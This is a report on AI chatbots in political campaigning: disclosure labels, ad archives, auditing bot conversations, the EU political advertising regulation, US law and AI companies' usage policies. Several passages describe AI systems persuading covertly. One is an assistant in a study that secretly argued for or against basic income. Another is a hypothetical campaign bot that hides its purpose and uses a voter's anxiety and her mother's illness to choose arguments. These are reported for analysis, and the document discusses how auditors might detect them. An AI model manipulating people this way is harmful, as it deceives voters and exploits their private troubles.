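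These results suggest that people resist more when they have a reason to question the chatbot's motives, but a warning can also make them resist the truth. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) instructed ChatGPT to remain truthful and had it talk to 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest warning cut persuasion by 28 per cent, and the share of people who gave up the mistaken belief entirely fell from 34 to 22 per cent.

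Democrats and Republicans each read a warning of bias against their own side, so the warning did not have to be accurate to work. Somebody who opposes vaccination could give the same warning about a health department's accurate chatbot. None of these experiments tested whether warnings help people tell good arguments from bad ones, which would be a better aim than making them doubt everything. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect of a notice may weaken as people get used to it.

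### What a label costs the sender

Labels can reduce trust in the campaign even when they don't make its message less persuasive. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Scott Brennen of New York University described a test in which his team showed people advertisements for invented candidates for county office, with Michigan's required AI label, Florida's, or none. According to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, viewers found candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when the advertisement had a label. A label on an attack advertisement hurt the candidate who paid for the advertisement more than the candidate it attacked.

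The penalty can fall on people who have done nothing wrong. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants made two versions of an advertisement for a fictional mayoral candidate, one with AI and one without. *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, in Campaigns & Elections, reports that viewers became more mistrustful when an AI disclaimer appeared, even on the version made without AI. Disclaimers in large type reduced trust, and many viewers missed those in small type. The association's members would benefit from lighter rules, but the foundation's result is consistent with the university's.

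In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw a notice revealing the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The AI label had no such effect. Campaigns therefore have the most reason to avoid the notice that works best. If notices are voluntary, honest campaigns lose trust while their rivals keep it. A campaign could also describe a persuasive bot as an information service, and voters would have no way to tell. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to outside audit.

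### The right to know

If people have a right to know, a disclosure succeeds when they notice and understand it, even if it changes nobody's mind. By that standard, some labels that failed to make people warier did well. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8 per cent of those who saw only the AI label remembered it. Platforms' usual small grey line about sponsorship does much worse. Jansen and Krämer (2023), in *Balancing perceptions of targeting*, showed 450 people an Instagram post with either the usual label or a more prominent notice about targeting. The prominent notice made people more likely to recognise that the post was targeted, and over four-fifths of those who saw it recalled it correctly.

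People who recognised the targeting tended to see more benefit in it, and were not more worried about privacy. That would be disappointing if the notice was meant to make them suspicious, but people who have a right to information are also entitled to decide that they don't mind being targeted.

People can detect some personalisation themselves. Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) noticed that an AI system's argument drew on their personal circumstances, though nobody had told them. Ruth can see that a text mentions her local hospital, but she can't see that the campaign chose the frightening version because of her anxiety score. A label that says only "AI-generated" leaves out the reason for that choice, which is what she would most want to know.

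### What ad archives contain

Journalists and opponents need more than a notice on a voter's phone. Meta and Google built ad archives, public databases of political advertisements, partly for them. Meyer (2025), in *A Cross-Country Analysis of Electoral Advertising on Meta and Google*, examined both archives with research teams covering 15 countries in the 2024 European elections. The archives gave the advertiser's name, the dates, the amount spent, and the ages, genders and places the advertiser had selected. They left out why the advertiser chose those groups, how many people clicked, and how AI systems had affected delivery. Of 19 items that new European rules would require, Meta fully provided nine and Google seven, though Meyer did not assess three of the 19.

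The archives were also awkward to search. Google's had no keyword search, so users could not look up every advertisement on a topic such as pensions. Meta's bulk data tool missed some advertisements in its public library. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, argue that gaps in disclosure are one reason nobody can draw firm conclusions about AI's role in elections.

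By August 2025, Meta had stopped showing which audiences advertisers had selected for these advertisements and showed only who had seen them. For Ireland, Meyer had to rely on this viewer data, in which parties seemed unusually likely to target men and women separately. Meyer suspects that the parties had targeted everybody, but can no longer check.

### Guessing the audience from the text

If an archive does not show whom an advertiser targeted, outsiders might infer it from the advertisement's wording. Islam and Goldwasser tested this on 227 climate advertisements from their collection of 21,372. Only one gender had seen 106 of them, and only one age group had seen the other 121. They asked o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, which group each advertisement was for. It answered correctly for 88.55 per cent of them, but for only two of the six that only people over 65 had seen.

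The overall figure overstates how well the model did, because the groups were uneven in size. The model was right for about 86 per cent of the age group advertisements, but always answering "25 to 44" would have been right for 68 per cent. It did better on gender, where it was right for about 91 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for always answering "women".

| Who saw the advertisement | Model answered "women" | Model answered "men" |
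|---|---|---|
| Only women (59) | 56 | 3 |
| Only men (47) | 7 | 40 |

Islam and Goldwasser used three measures to test whether the model treated the groups fairly.

- **Demographic parity** normally means that a model gives a particular answer equally often for every group. Even a perfect model would fail that test here, because the right answers differ. The researchers instead divided the number of times the model named a group by the number of advertisements the group had seen. This gives 63 ÷ 59 = 1.07 for women and 43 ÷ 47 = 0.91 for men.
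- **Equal opportunity** means that the model is equally good at recognising each group's advertisements. It recognised 56 ÷ 59, or 95 per cent, of the women's and 40 ÷ 47, or 85 per cent, of the men's. The gap of 10 percentage points could be chance (P = 0.086).
- **Predictive equality** means that the model is equally likely to name each group by mistake. It wrongly answered "women" for 7 of the 47 men's advertisements (15 per cent) and "men" for 3 of the 59 women's (5 per cent). The researchers give 7 per cent for the first figure, which does not match their counts.

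A more serious problem for an auditor is that the researchers told the model not to answer "both" or "neutral". If an auditor used the same instructions on the other 21,145 advertisements, the model would name a target for every one, including any that the advertiser had meant for everybody. The model also relied on stereotypes, classifying an advertisement about wind turbines and fish as aimed at men on the grounds that men might be interested in fishing. It could easily miss a campaign that targeted women with a message about engineering.

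The answers that Islam and Goldwasser counted as right may be wrong, because ad delivery can skew an audience without the advertiser's knowledge. Chance can also skew a tiny audience. If five people see an advertisement that is equally likely to reach men and women, they will all be the same gender one time in 16, so about 62 of 1,000 such advertisements would appear to target one gender.

An opponent who wants to answer a campaign's promise still needs to know who heard it, whether or not the campaign meant to reach them. But an investigator trying to decide whether a campaign deliberately left women out needs to know which targeting settings it chose.

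### Why conversations defeat archives

An advertising archive works because one entry can record an advertisement that thousands of people saw. A texting bot writes different replies to each person, so there is no fixed advertisement to record. The campaign could instead file the opening text, the bot's instructions and the material it draws on. This would reveal nothing about any voter, and if the bot had been instructed to hide its purpose, outsiders would find out. But they still could not tell what the bot had promised a particular voter.

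Auditors could find out more by posing as voters. They could ask about the wind farm once as a villager and once as an environmentalist, then compare the answers. This also avoids exposing real people's messages. But a campaign that recognised the auditors' phone numbers could connect them to a bot that behaves better than the one voters use, and the auditors may not ask what real voters ask.

Real voters could donate their conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used this approach to study companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends. Of the 553 donated transcripts, only 145 remained after the researchers removed role-play and very short exchanges. The donors chose what to share, and the transcripts did not include the chatbots' settings.

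Larger collections have similar gaps. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.3 million conversations with general chatbots and found political content in 3.9 per cent. The conversations came from people who had agreed to their release, accepted a test site's terms or made them public through a link, so they do not represent all users. Donors choose to share their conversations, but other people mentioned in them may not have agreed. If Ruth donates her conversation with the campaign's bot, strangers will learn that her mother is in hospital without anyone having asked her mother.

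### Logs, samples and access for researchers

A more reliable method would be to make campaigns log every conversation and let auditors read a random sample. If a bot makes an unapproved promise in 100 of its 10,000 conversations, auditors who read 300 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Rarer faults require much larger samples. If only ten conversations contain such a promise, auditors would need to read about 2,600 for the same chance.

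Auditing may also catch covert persuasion, if the auditors know what to look for. Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week for eight weeks with an assistant that secretly argued for or against basic income. The subject came up in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when the assistant argued in favour and 1.8 when it argued against, or roughly 2 to 4 in every 100. An auditor who sampled 100 conversations would probably find a few of these, but might not notice anything odd about a passing remark unless several remarks leaned the same way. Velez and colleagues argue that a company has to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate.

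Sampling reduces privacy, because strangers read what some voters believed was a private exchange. Removing names helps, but it doesn't hide an unusual illness or a family dispute. Giving auditors only the bot's side can still reveal what a voter said, as in the reply to Ruth that began "I'm so sorry about your mother". Software could search the full log for promises and show auditors only those passages, though it might miss problems that nobody had thought to look for.

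The log is itself a risk because it would put thousands of people's political opinions and personal troubles in one place, where hackers could steal them and the campaign could use them to plan its next messages. An independent body could hold the log, keep the campaign from using it for targeting and delete it after a fixed period. That period should not be too short, because the public did not see Vote Leave's targeted advertisements until two years after the referendum.

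Researchers would need more information than auditors do. To find out whether a bot gives women vaguer answers or makes more mistakes in Spanish, they would have to link transcripts to people's traits, which makes individuals easier to identify. They could work on a secure system that lets them export totals but not transcripts. Even then, the case for access is strongest for large campaigns, which have enough conversations to reveal a pattern and affect enough voters to justify the intrusion.

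Filing the instructions and testing the bot with invented voters should come first, since neither exposes a real voter's messages. A campaign could also give any voter who asks a copy of her conversation and the data it used to choose her. Ruth could then decide whether to show the opposing candidate what the bot had told her. If an independent body held the log, it could confirm that her copy was genuine, so the campaign could not dismiss it as a fake.

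## Laws and company rules on targeted political messages

European Union law already gives voters some of the information Ruth would want and limits the data a campaign may use to target her. American law deals more with how a campaign contacts her and leaves the campaign mostly free to use what it knows about her.

### What the EU regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages from parties, candidates and elected officials, unless the messages are purely private or commercial. It also covers messages from anyone else that are both likely and intended to influence an election, a referendum or a law. Either kind of message is normally covered only if someone pays for it, produces it in-house or sends it as part of a wider campaign.

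The regulation does not cover personal opinions, newspapers' editorial content or official information about how to vote. It also would not cover an EU government's advice on candles and fire safety, but it would cover a charity's paid campaign for a smoking ban. It would probably also cover the European Commission's advertisements on X for its own proposal, because they were meant to influence a law.

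Every political advertisement, in print or online, must carry a label that names the sponsor and the election or law concerned, and discloses any targeting. The label leads to a longer notice about how much the sponsor paid, whether the money came from outside the EU and, where feasible, how many people saw the advertisement. Online advertisements and their notices stay in a public European repository for seven years. In the three months before an election, publishers may not sell related advertising to most sponsors from outside the EU.

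Stricter conditions apply when anyone uses personal data to target or deliver a political advertisement online:

- Whoever controls the data must have collected it from the person concerned.
- That person must have explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- Nobody may profile people with special category data, such as political opinions, religion or health.
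- Nobody may target a person they know to be at least a year under voting age.

Consent can't override the ban on profiling with special category data. Under the regulation's preamble, an inference about someone's beliefs counts as such data even if it is wrong, whatever the advertiser calls the category. Using an interest in *The Breakfast Club* as a proxy for ethnic origin could therefore be as unlawful as targeting the group by name.

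A German party that gets voters' addresses from the civil register can still send those voters letters. It could not upload the list to a social media platform for targeting, because it got the data from the register and not from the voters themselves.

Advertisers who use personal data must explain which groups they chose or excluded, why, and what part AI played in targeting or delivery. Parties and charities may send newsletters to members and subscribers without meeting these conditions, provided they don't use personal data to choose which of them receive a newsletter or to vary the message.

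### What it adds to older EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets organisations use some personal data without consent and allows several exceptions to its ban on using sensitive data. The EU's new regulation on political advertising removes those exceptions for targeting political advertisements online and requires consent even for ordinary data such as age.

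The Digital Services Act already bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling with special category data. It also requires the largest platforms to keep public archives of advertisements. The new regulation extends the profiling ban to parties and consultants, and the archive requirement to smaller websites.

Data protection authorities supervise targeting, while other national bodies supervise labels and notices, according to *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026). Ireland has split enforcement among three bodies. Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover, but the regulation sets no minimum, so companies may prefer to base themselves in lenient countries.

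### Why Google and Meta left

Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU on 22 September 2025, and Meta followed on 6 October. Google objected that the EU's definition of political advertising could cover so many issues that it would be hard to identify such advertisements reliably at scale. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties" and argued that the rules would make people see less relevant advertising.

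Michael McGrath, the European commissioner responsible for the regulation, said in answer to a question in the European Parliament that the regulation does not ban political advertising. His answer implies that the companies chose to leave.

The companies faced real difficulties. Google had previously counted only election advertising as political, so it would have had to classify far more advertisements. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, heard similar complaints from publishers and advertisers in March 2026. According to its *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026), participants said consent systems were too expensive for smaller publishers, and no widely available tool could collect consent for political advertising separately.

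A company that bans political advertisements still has to identify them. Meta's ban covers more subjects than the law does, including health, the economy and the environment, according to *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2025) by the rights group Liberties. *Political Advertising After the TTPA* (Sifaoui, 2025) notes that a mistake under a company's own policy harms its reputation, while a mistake under the regulation creates legal risk.

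The platforms could also have delivered political advertisements without using personal data, but their auctions depend on it. When a platform predicts that Ana is more likely than Ben to click on the bus advertisement, it uses an ad delivery technique that would need consent from both of them. Meta would have had to build another delivery method, such as showing political advertisements at random within a district, and it had little financial reason to do so. Parties in all 27 member states spent only about €9 million on its platforms for the 2024 European elections, while Meta's revenue that year exceeded $160 billion.

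### Where campaigning went

Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026 was an early test of the bans. Fidesz, then the governing party, had relied heavily on online advertising. It and its allies spent about €4.3 million on Meta and Google advertisements during the 2024 European election campaign, and had outspent the whole opposition in earlier elections.

Liberties gathered reports from Hungarian journalists and researchers in the autumn of 2025. In August, someone had offered the owners of about 50 meme accounts up to €10,000 each for their pages. Several owners suspected that the buyer wanted apolitical accounts with many followers to use later for pro-government messaging.

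After Meta's ban began, a pro-government group paid to promote three AI-generated videos mocking the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, including one styled after the video game Minecraft. The videos reached more than 3.5 million users within weeks. Because Meta had not classified them as political, its archive did not show how much the group had spent or how large an audience it had tried to reach.

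Other advertisers started again after each removal. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes a Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures"), which ran 121 advertisements for five AI-generated videos in the 50 days up to 10 April. Meta classified all 121 as political and removed individual advertisements, often quickly. In 96 per cent of the cases the researchers observed, the page relaunched the same content on the day the previous advertisement ended or the day after.

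Meta removed a larger share of what monitors reported than the other platforms did. Google removed none of the 15 advertisements that the research institute Political Capital reported to it, although Meta had already taken down nearly identical ones. The Irish Times reported in *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) that politicians' advertisements were still appearing on Meta's platforms in Ireland almost a year after the ban. Meta told the newspaper that it rejects such advertisements when it learns of them.

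The withdrawal also damaged the historical record. Bressanelli and Bernardi report that Google removed seven years of EU political advertising from its archive. Political Capital found that Google had moved 60 to 70 per cent of the previous year's advertisements by major Hungarian parties into other categories, including "Home & Garden". Google's archive later showed an end date of 22 September for some advertisements that had run after its ban began.

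The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of pro-democracy organisations, had warned in *A Regulation Without a Market* that campaigns would move to influencers, bots and other channels that are harder to monitor. The Hungarian cases fit that prediction, but they can't show how much campaigning moved, because the archives needed for a comparison are gone or incomplete. The regulation's effects may also reach beyond Europe. Sifaoui reports that several other platforms quietly changed their political advertising rules as the regulation approached, some of them for users outside the EU too.

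### Which parties lost reach

Germany's mainstream parties bought far more online advertising than the far right before the February 2025 federal election. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) reports that political advertisers spent about €14 million in the months before the vote. The AfD spent roughly €385,000 of that, or 2.75 per cent, while the Greens spent about ten times as much and the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats about five times as much each. By Saxony-Anhalt's state election in September 2026, all the parties' paid reach on the big platforms was close to zero.

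Who Targets Me, which tracks online political advertising, concludes that the regulation helped the AfD, whose supporters spread its messages without paying. That is plausible, but the other parties lost less than the spending figures suggest. Bär and colleagues found that in 2021 a euro bought the AfD more than five times as many showings as it bought the Greens, so if the Greens had spent ten times as much as the AfD, they would have got less than twice as many showings. Experiments on campaign advertising also suggest that losing those showings would change few votes, and Who Targets Me accepts that advertising did not decide the result.

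In Hungary, by contrast, the governing party, Fidesz, had been the biggest buyer of political ads, so a ban that worked would have cut its paid reach the most. A ban therefore hurts whoever relied on paid ads, whatever their politics, including new candidates with few followers.

These restrictions can also hurt charities. If a European vaccination charity wanted to copy the Mexican campaigns on Facebook, Meta might treat its advertisements as social issue advertising and refuse them.

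### What was unfinished at the end of 2026

The European repository should have filled some of the gap that the companies' archives left. The Commission adopted technical rules for it in April 2026 and launched a pilot on 12 October, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Publishers could use the pilot voluntarily, as The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reported, but the repository was not yet fully operational. Even a complete version will contain little from Meta and Google while they refuse political advertisements. Liberties wants the Commission to make them file any that appear anyway.

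The data protection board was also still drafting its guidelines on targeting in June 2026 and appears not to have finished them by the end of the year. Advertisers who want to comply have therefore had to guess what several terms mean. Some participants at the board's event disagreed about whether using IP addresses to show an advertisement in only one town counts as targeting.

McGrath was due to meet companies and other groups on 4 November to review the regulation's first year, according to the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission asked for evidence on how to make the large platforms' general ad archives more useful.

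### Applying the EU rules to a texting bot

Suppose Ruth lived in an EU country and a party's bot texted her about the hospital. The opening text would be political advertising, because it comes from a party and the definition covers any means of communication. The table applies the targeting conditions to the rest of the conversation.

| Condition | What the bot does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
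| Data collected from the person | Uses what Ruth writes | Met, but not for a phone number from a data firm |
| Explicit, separate consent | Carries on because Ruth replied | Breached unless it asks first and she clearly agrees |
| No profiling with special category data | Uses her political views to pick its next argument | Probably breached, even if she consents |
| No targeting of people a year or more under voting age | Doesn't ask her age | Met, unless a user says she is 15 |

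Ruth's remark about her mother is health data, and her mother has not consented. The party probably breaches both the regulation and the GDPR if it stores the remark and uses it to choose a later text about hospital care.

The hardest question is when answering someone becomes profiling them. While preparing its guidelines, the EDPB (2026) asked advertisers how they distinguish "permissible personalisation and prohibited profiling", and they had no settled answer. If Ruth asks when the emergency department will close, the bot can give her the date without evaluating her. If it infers from her question that she leans left and chooses an argument to match, it is using a political opinion to predict what will persuade her. Many replies would fall between those two cases, because the bot may adapt to what Ruth has written without the party scoring her.

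It's also unclear whether the targeting conditions apply to ordinary text messages. They cover only "online" political advertising, and the regulation doesn't define "online". A conversation in a messaging app seems to qualify, but a text sent over the phone network may not. That distinction would be odd, since the same bot could hold the same conversation either way.

If each reply counts as a separate online advertisement, the duty to publish, read literally, would require the party to put the bot's message about Ruth's mother in a public database. The authorities would presumably reject that reading, but they have not yet decided what a party should file instead.

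The EU's AI Act classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk if voters see their output. This bot would probably qualify, and its developer would then have to manage risks and keep records, among other duties. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those duties until 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review.

### Federal and state rules in the United States

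The United States has no federal law like the EU's conditions on targeting. The main federal limit on campaign bots is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. It requires callers, including political campaigns, to get a person's consent before calling or texting their mobile phone with an automatic dialling system, or calling them with an artificial or recorded voice.

In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court read "automatic dialling system" narrowly, as equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence. Software that texts people from a voter file generally falls outside that definition. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission decided that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial. A campaign would therefore need consent for a call from an AI caller like Ashley, but usually not for a text from a bot that holds the same conversation. In 2025 the Supreme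 Court ruled that trial judges need not follow the commission's reading of the act, which makes the rule on AI voices less secure.

Javaid reported in July 2026 that North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. New Jersey was considering a similar requirement for campaigns that use generative AI to give voters election information.

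California's 2018 bot law forbids people to use a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence their vote. It doesn't impose a general duty to disclose, but a clear disclosure protects the sender. As first passed, the law covered automated accounts on public-facing websites and apps, so it was doubtful that it applied to ordinary text messages.

Republicans in Congress had planned to override state AI laws. According to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026), the midterm elections made that less likely because Democrats won the Senate and were projected to take the House.

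Companies also set some of their own limits. According to *Meta outlines political ad restrictions* (Hutchinson, 2026), Meta still carries political advertisements in the United States, but it restricted campaign promotions in the week before the midterms, as it had in earlier elections.

### What American free-speech law allows

The First Amendment makes some limits on political messages much easier to defend than others. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants challenged the federal ban on automated calls to mobile phones. The Supreme Court kept the general ban and struck down only an exception for calls to collect government debts. A rule about the method of contact can therefore survive if it treats all subjects alike.

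Limits on using data are harder to defend in US courts. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to tailor their marketing to individual doctors. The majority held that the law restricted speech based on its content and on who was speaking. A US version of the EU's consent rule that applied only to political messages would be open to the same objection, and courts protect political speech more strongly than marketing.

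Courts have been more willing to uphold disclosure rules. In *Citizens United* (2010), which freed companies to spend money on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld rules that make sponsors identify themselves. But courts can reject a labelling rule that is too burdensome. In 2024 a federal judge blocked a California law on deceptive election content after the maker of an AI parody of Kamala Harris sued. The law allowed labelled parodies, but the required lettering was so large that it would have filled the screen of his video. A short line saying "this is an automated assistant for the bus campaign" would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge.

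### What AI companies forbid

A campaign's bot is also subject to the rules of the company whose model it uses. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 banned all political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had a similar ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibited misleading claims about democratic processes, and passing off AI content as human work in order to deceive, but it did not ban campaigning itself.

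Under those versions, the county bus campaign could not use OpenAI's models even for a plain leaflet. Anthropic would allow the leaflet but probably not a bot that chose arguments from each voter's record. Google would allow both if the bot was truthful and did not impersonate the candidate.

The companies have enforced such rules unevenly. In August 2023 The Washington Post found that ChatGPT would write messages urging particular groups, such as suburban women in their forties, to vote for Donald Trump, although OpenAI's policy already forbade targeted campaign material. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the developer of a bot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate. The bot had attracted press coverage, and OpenAI might have taken longer to act against one that hadn't.

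Newer models from all three companies also readily produced political arguments in the 2026 experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le. This suggests that the companies rely mostly on finding and suspending offending accounts, since a model that produces such arguments for a researcher would probably produce them for a political consultant. The experiments did not test compliance with the policies, however, because academic research is different from campaigning. A campaign can also avoid the policies by running a freely available model on its own computers.

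### Comparing bans, consent and disclosure

A ban on political advertising stops the skewed auctions and the uneven prices, if the platform enforces it. It does not affect texts, paid influencers or a meme account that changes owners. It also restricts people who obey it more than those who evade it. The operators of Dog Adventures kept returning for seven weeks, while a local candidate who followed the rules would have bought no ads. OpenAI's general ban has the same weakness, because it denies a volunteer help with a leaflet but may not stop a consultant who hides an account's purpose.

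Narrower bans would silence fewer people. No honest campaign needs to send voters a false polling date, buy their anxiety scores or have a bot claim that it loses sleep worrying about them. Lawmakers could ban these practices without deciding whether political advertising or AI is good in general.

Consent rules protect privacy best, but a bot would keep most of its power to persuade. The rules would stop the campaign from using an anxiety score that Ruth never agreed to, and from building a file on her mother.

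Requiring consent for targeting mainly disadvantages people who pay little attention to politics. If one in ten of the 12,000 people the bus campaign matched to accounts agreed to targeting, the campaign could target only 1,200. Those people would probably be the most interested in politics, and the campaign might never reach the bus passenger who ignores local news. The disadvantage would be small if the campaign could still show an untargeted advertisement to everybody in the county. The regulation allows this, but Meta and Google no longer offer it in the EU.

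Disclosure rules silence the fewest people, but small groups have to keep records, and people with unpopular views may not want their names on an advertisement. A label alone does little to make readers warier, but a public archive lets opponents answer claims that they would otherwise never see. Alliance4Europe could trace the relaunched videos only because Meta's archive had recorded them.

Who Targets Me argues that the EU should have limited itself to transparency and checks on advertisers, because the platforms would then probably have continued to carry political advertisements. That is uncertain, since Google's main complaint was about the definition of political advertising, which would have caused the same trouble in a law that only required labels. EPD would rather keep the limits on profiling, exempt charities' campaigns that pose no risk to elections, and have the platforms reconsider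 carrying advertisements that don't rely on tracking.

EPD's approach seems better, because a targeted advertisement still violates privacy when the campaign labels it. The approach needs a clear legal way to run untargeted advertisements, with a definition that publishers can apply and guidance on whether they may limit an advertisement to one town. A company could still refuse to sell untargeted advertisements, but it could no longer give the consent rules as its reason.
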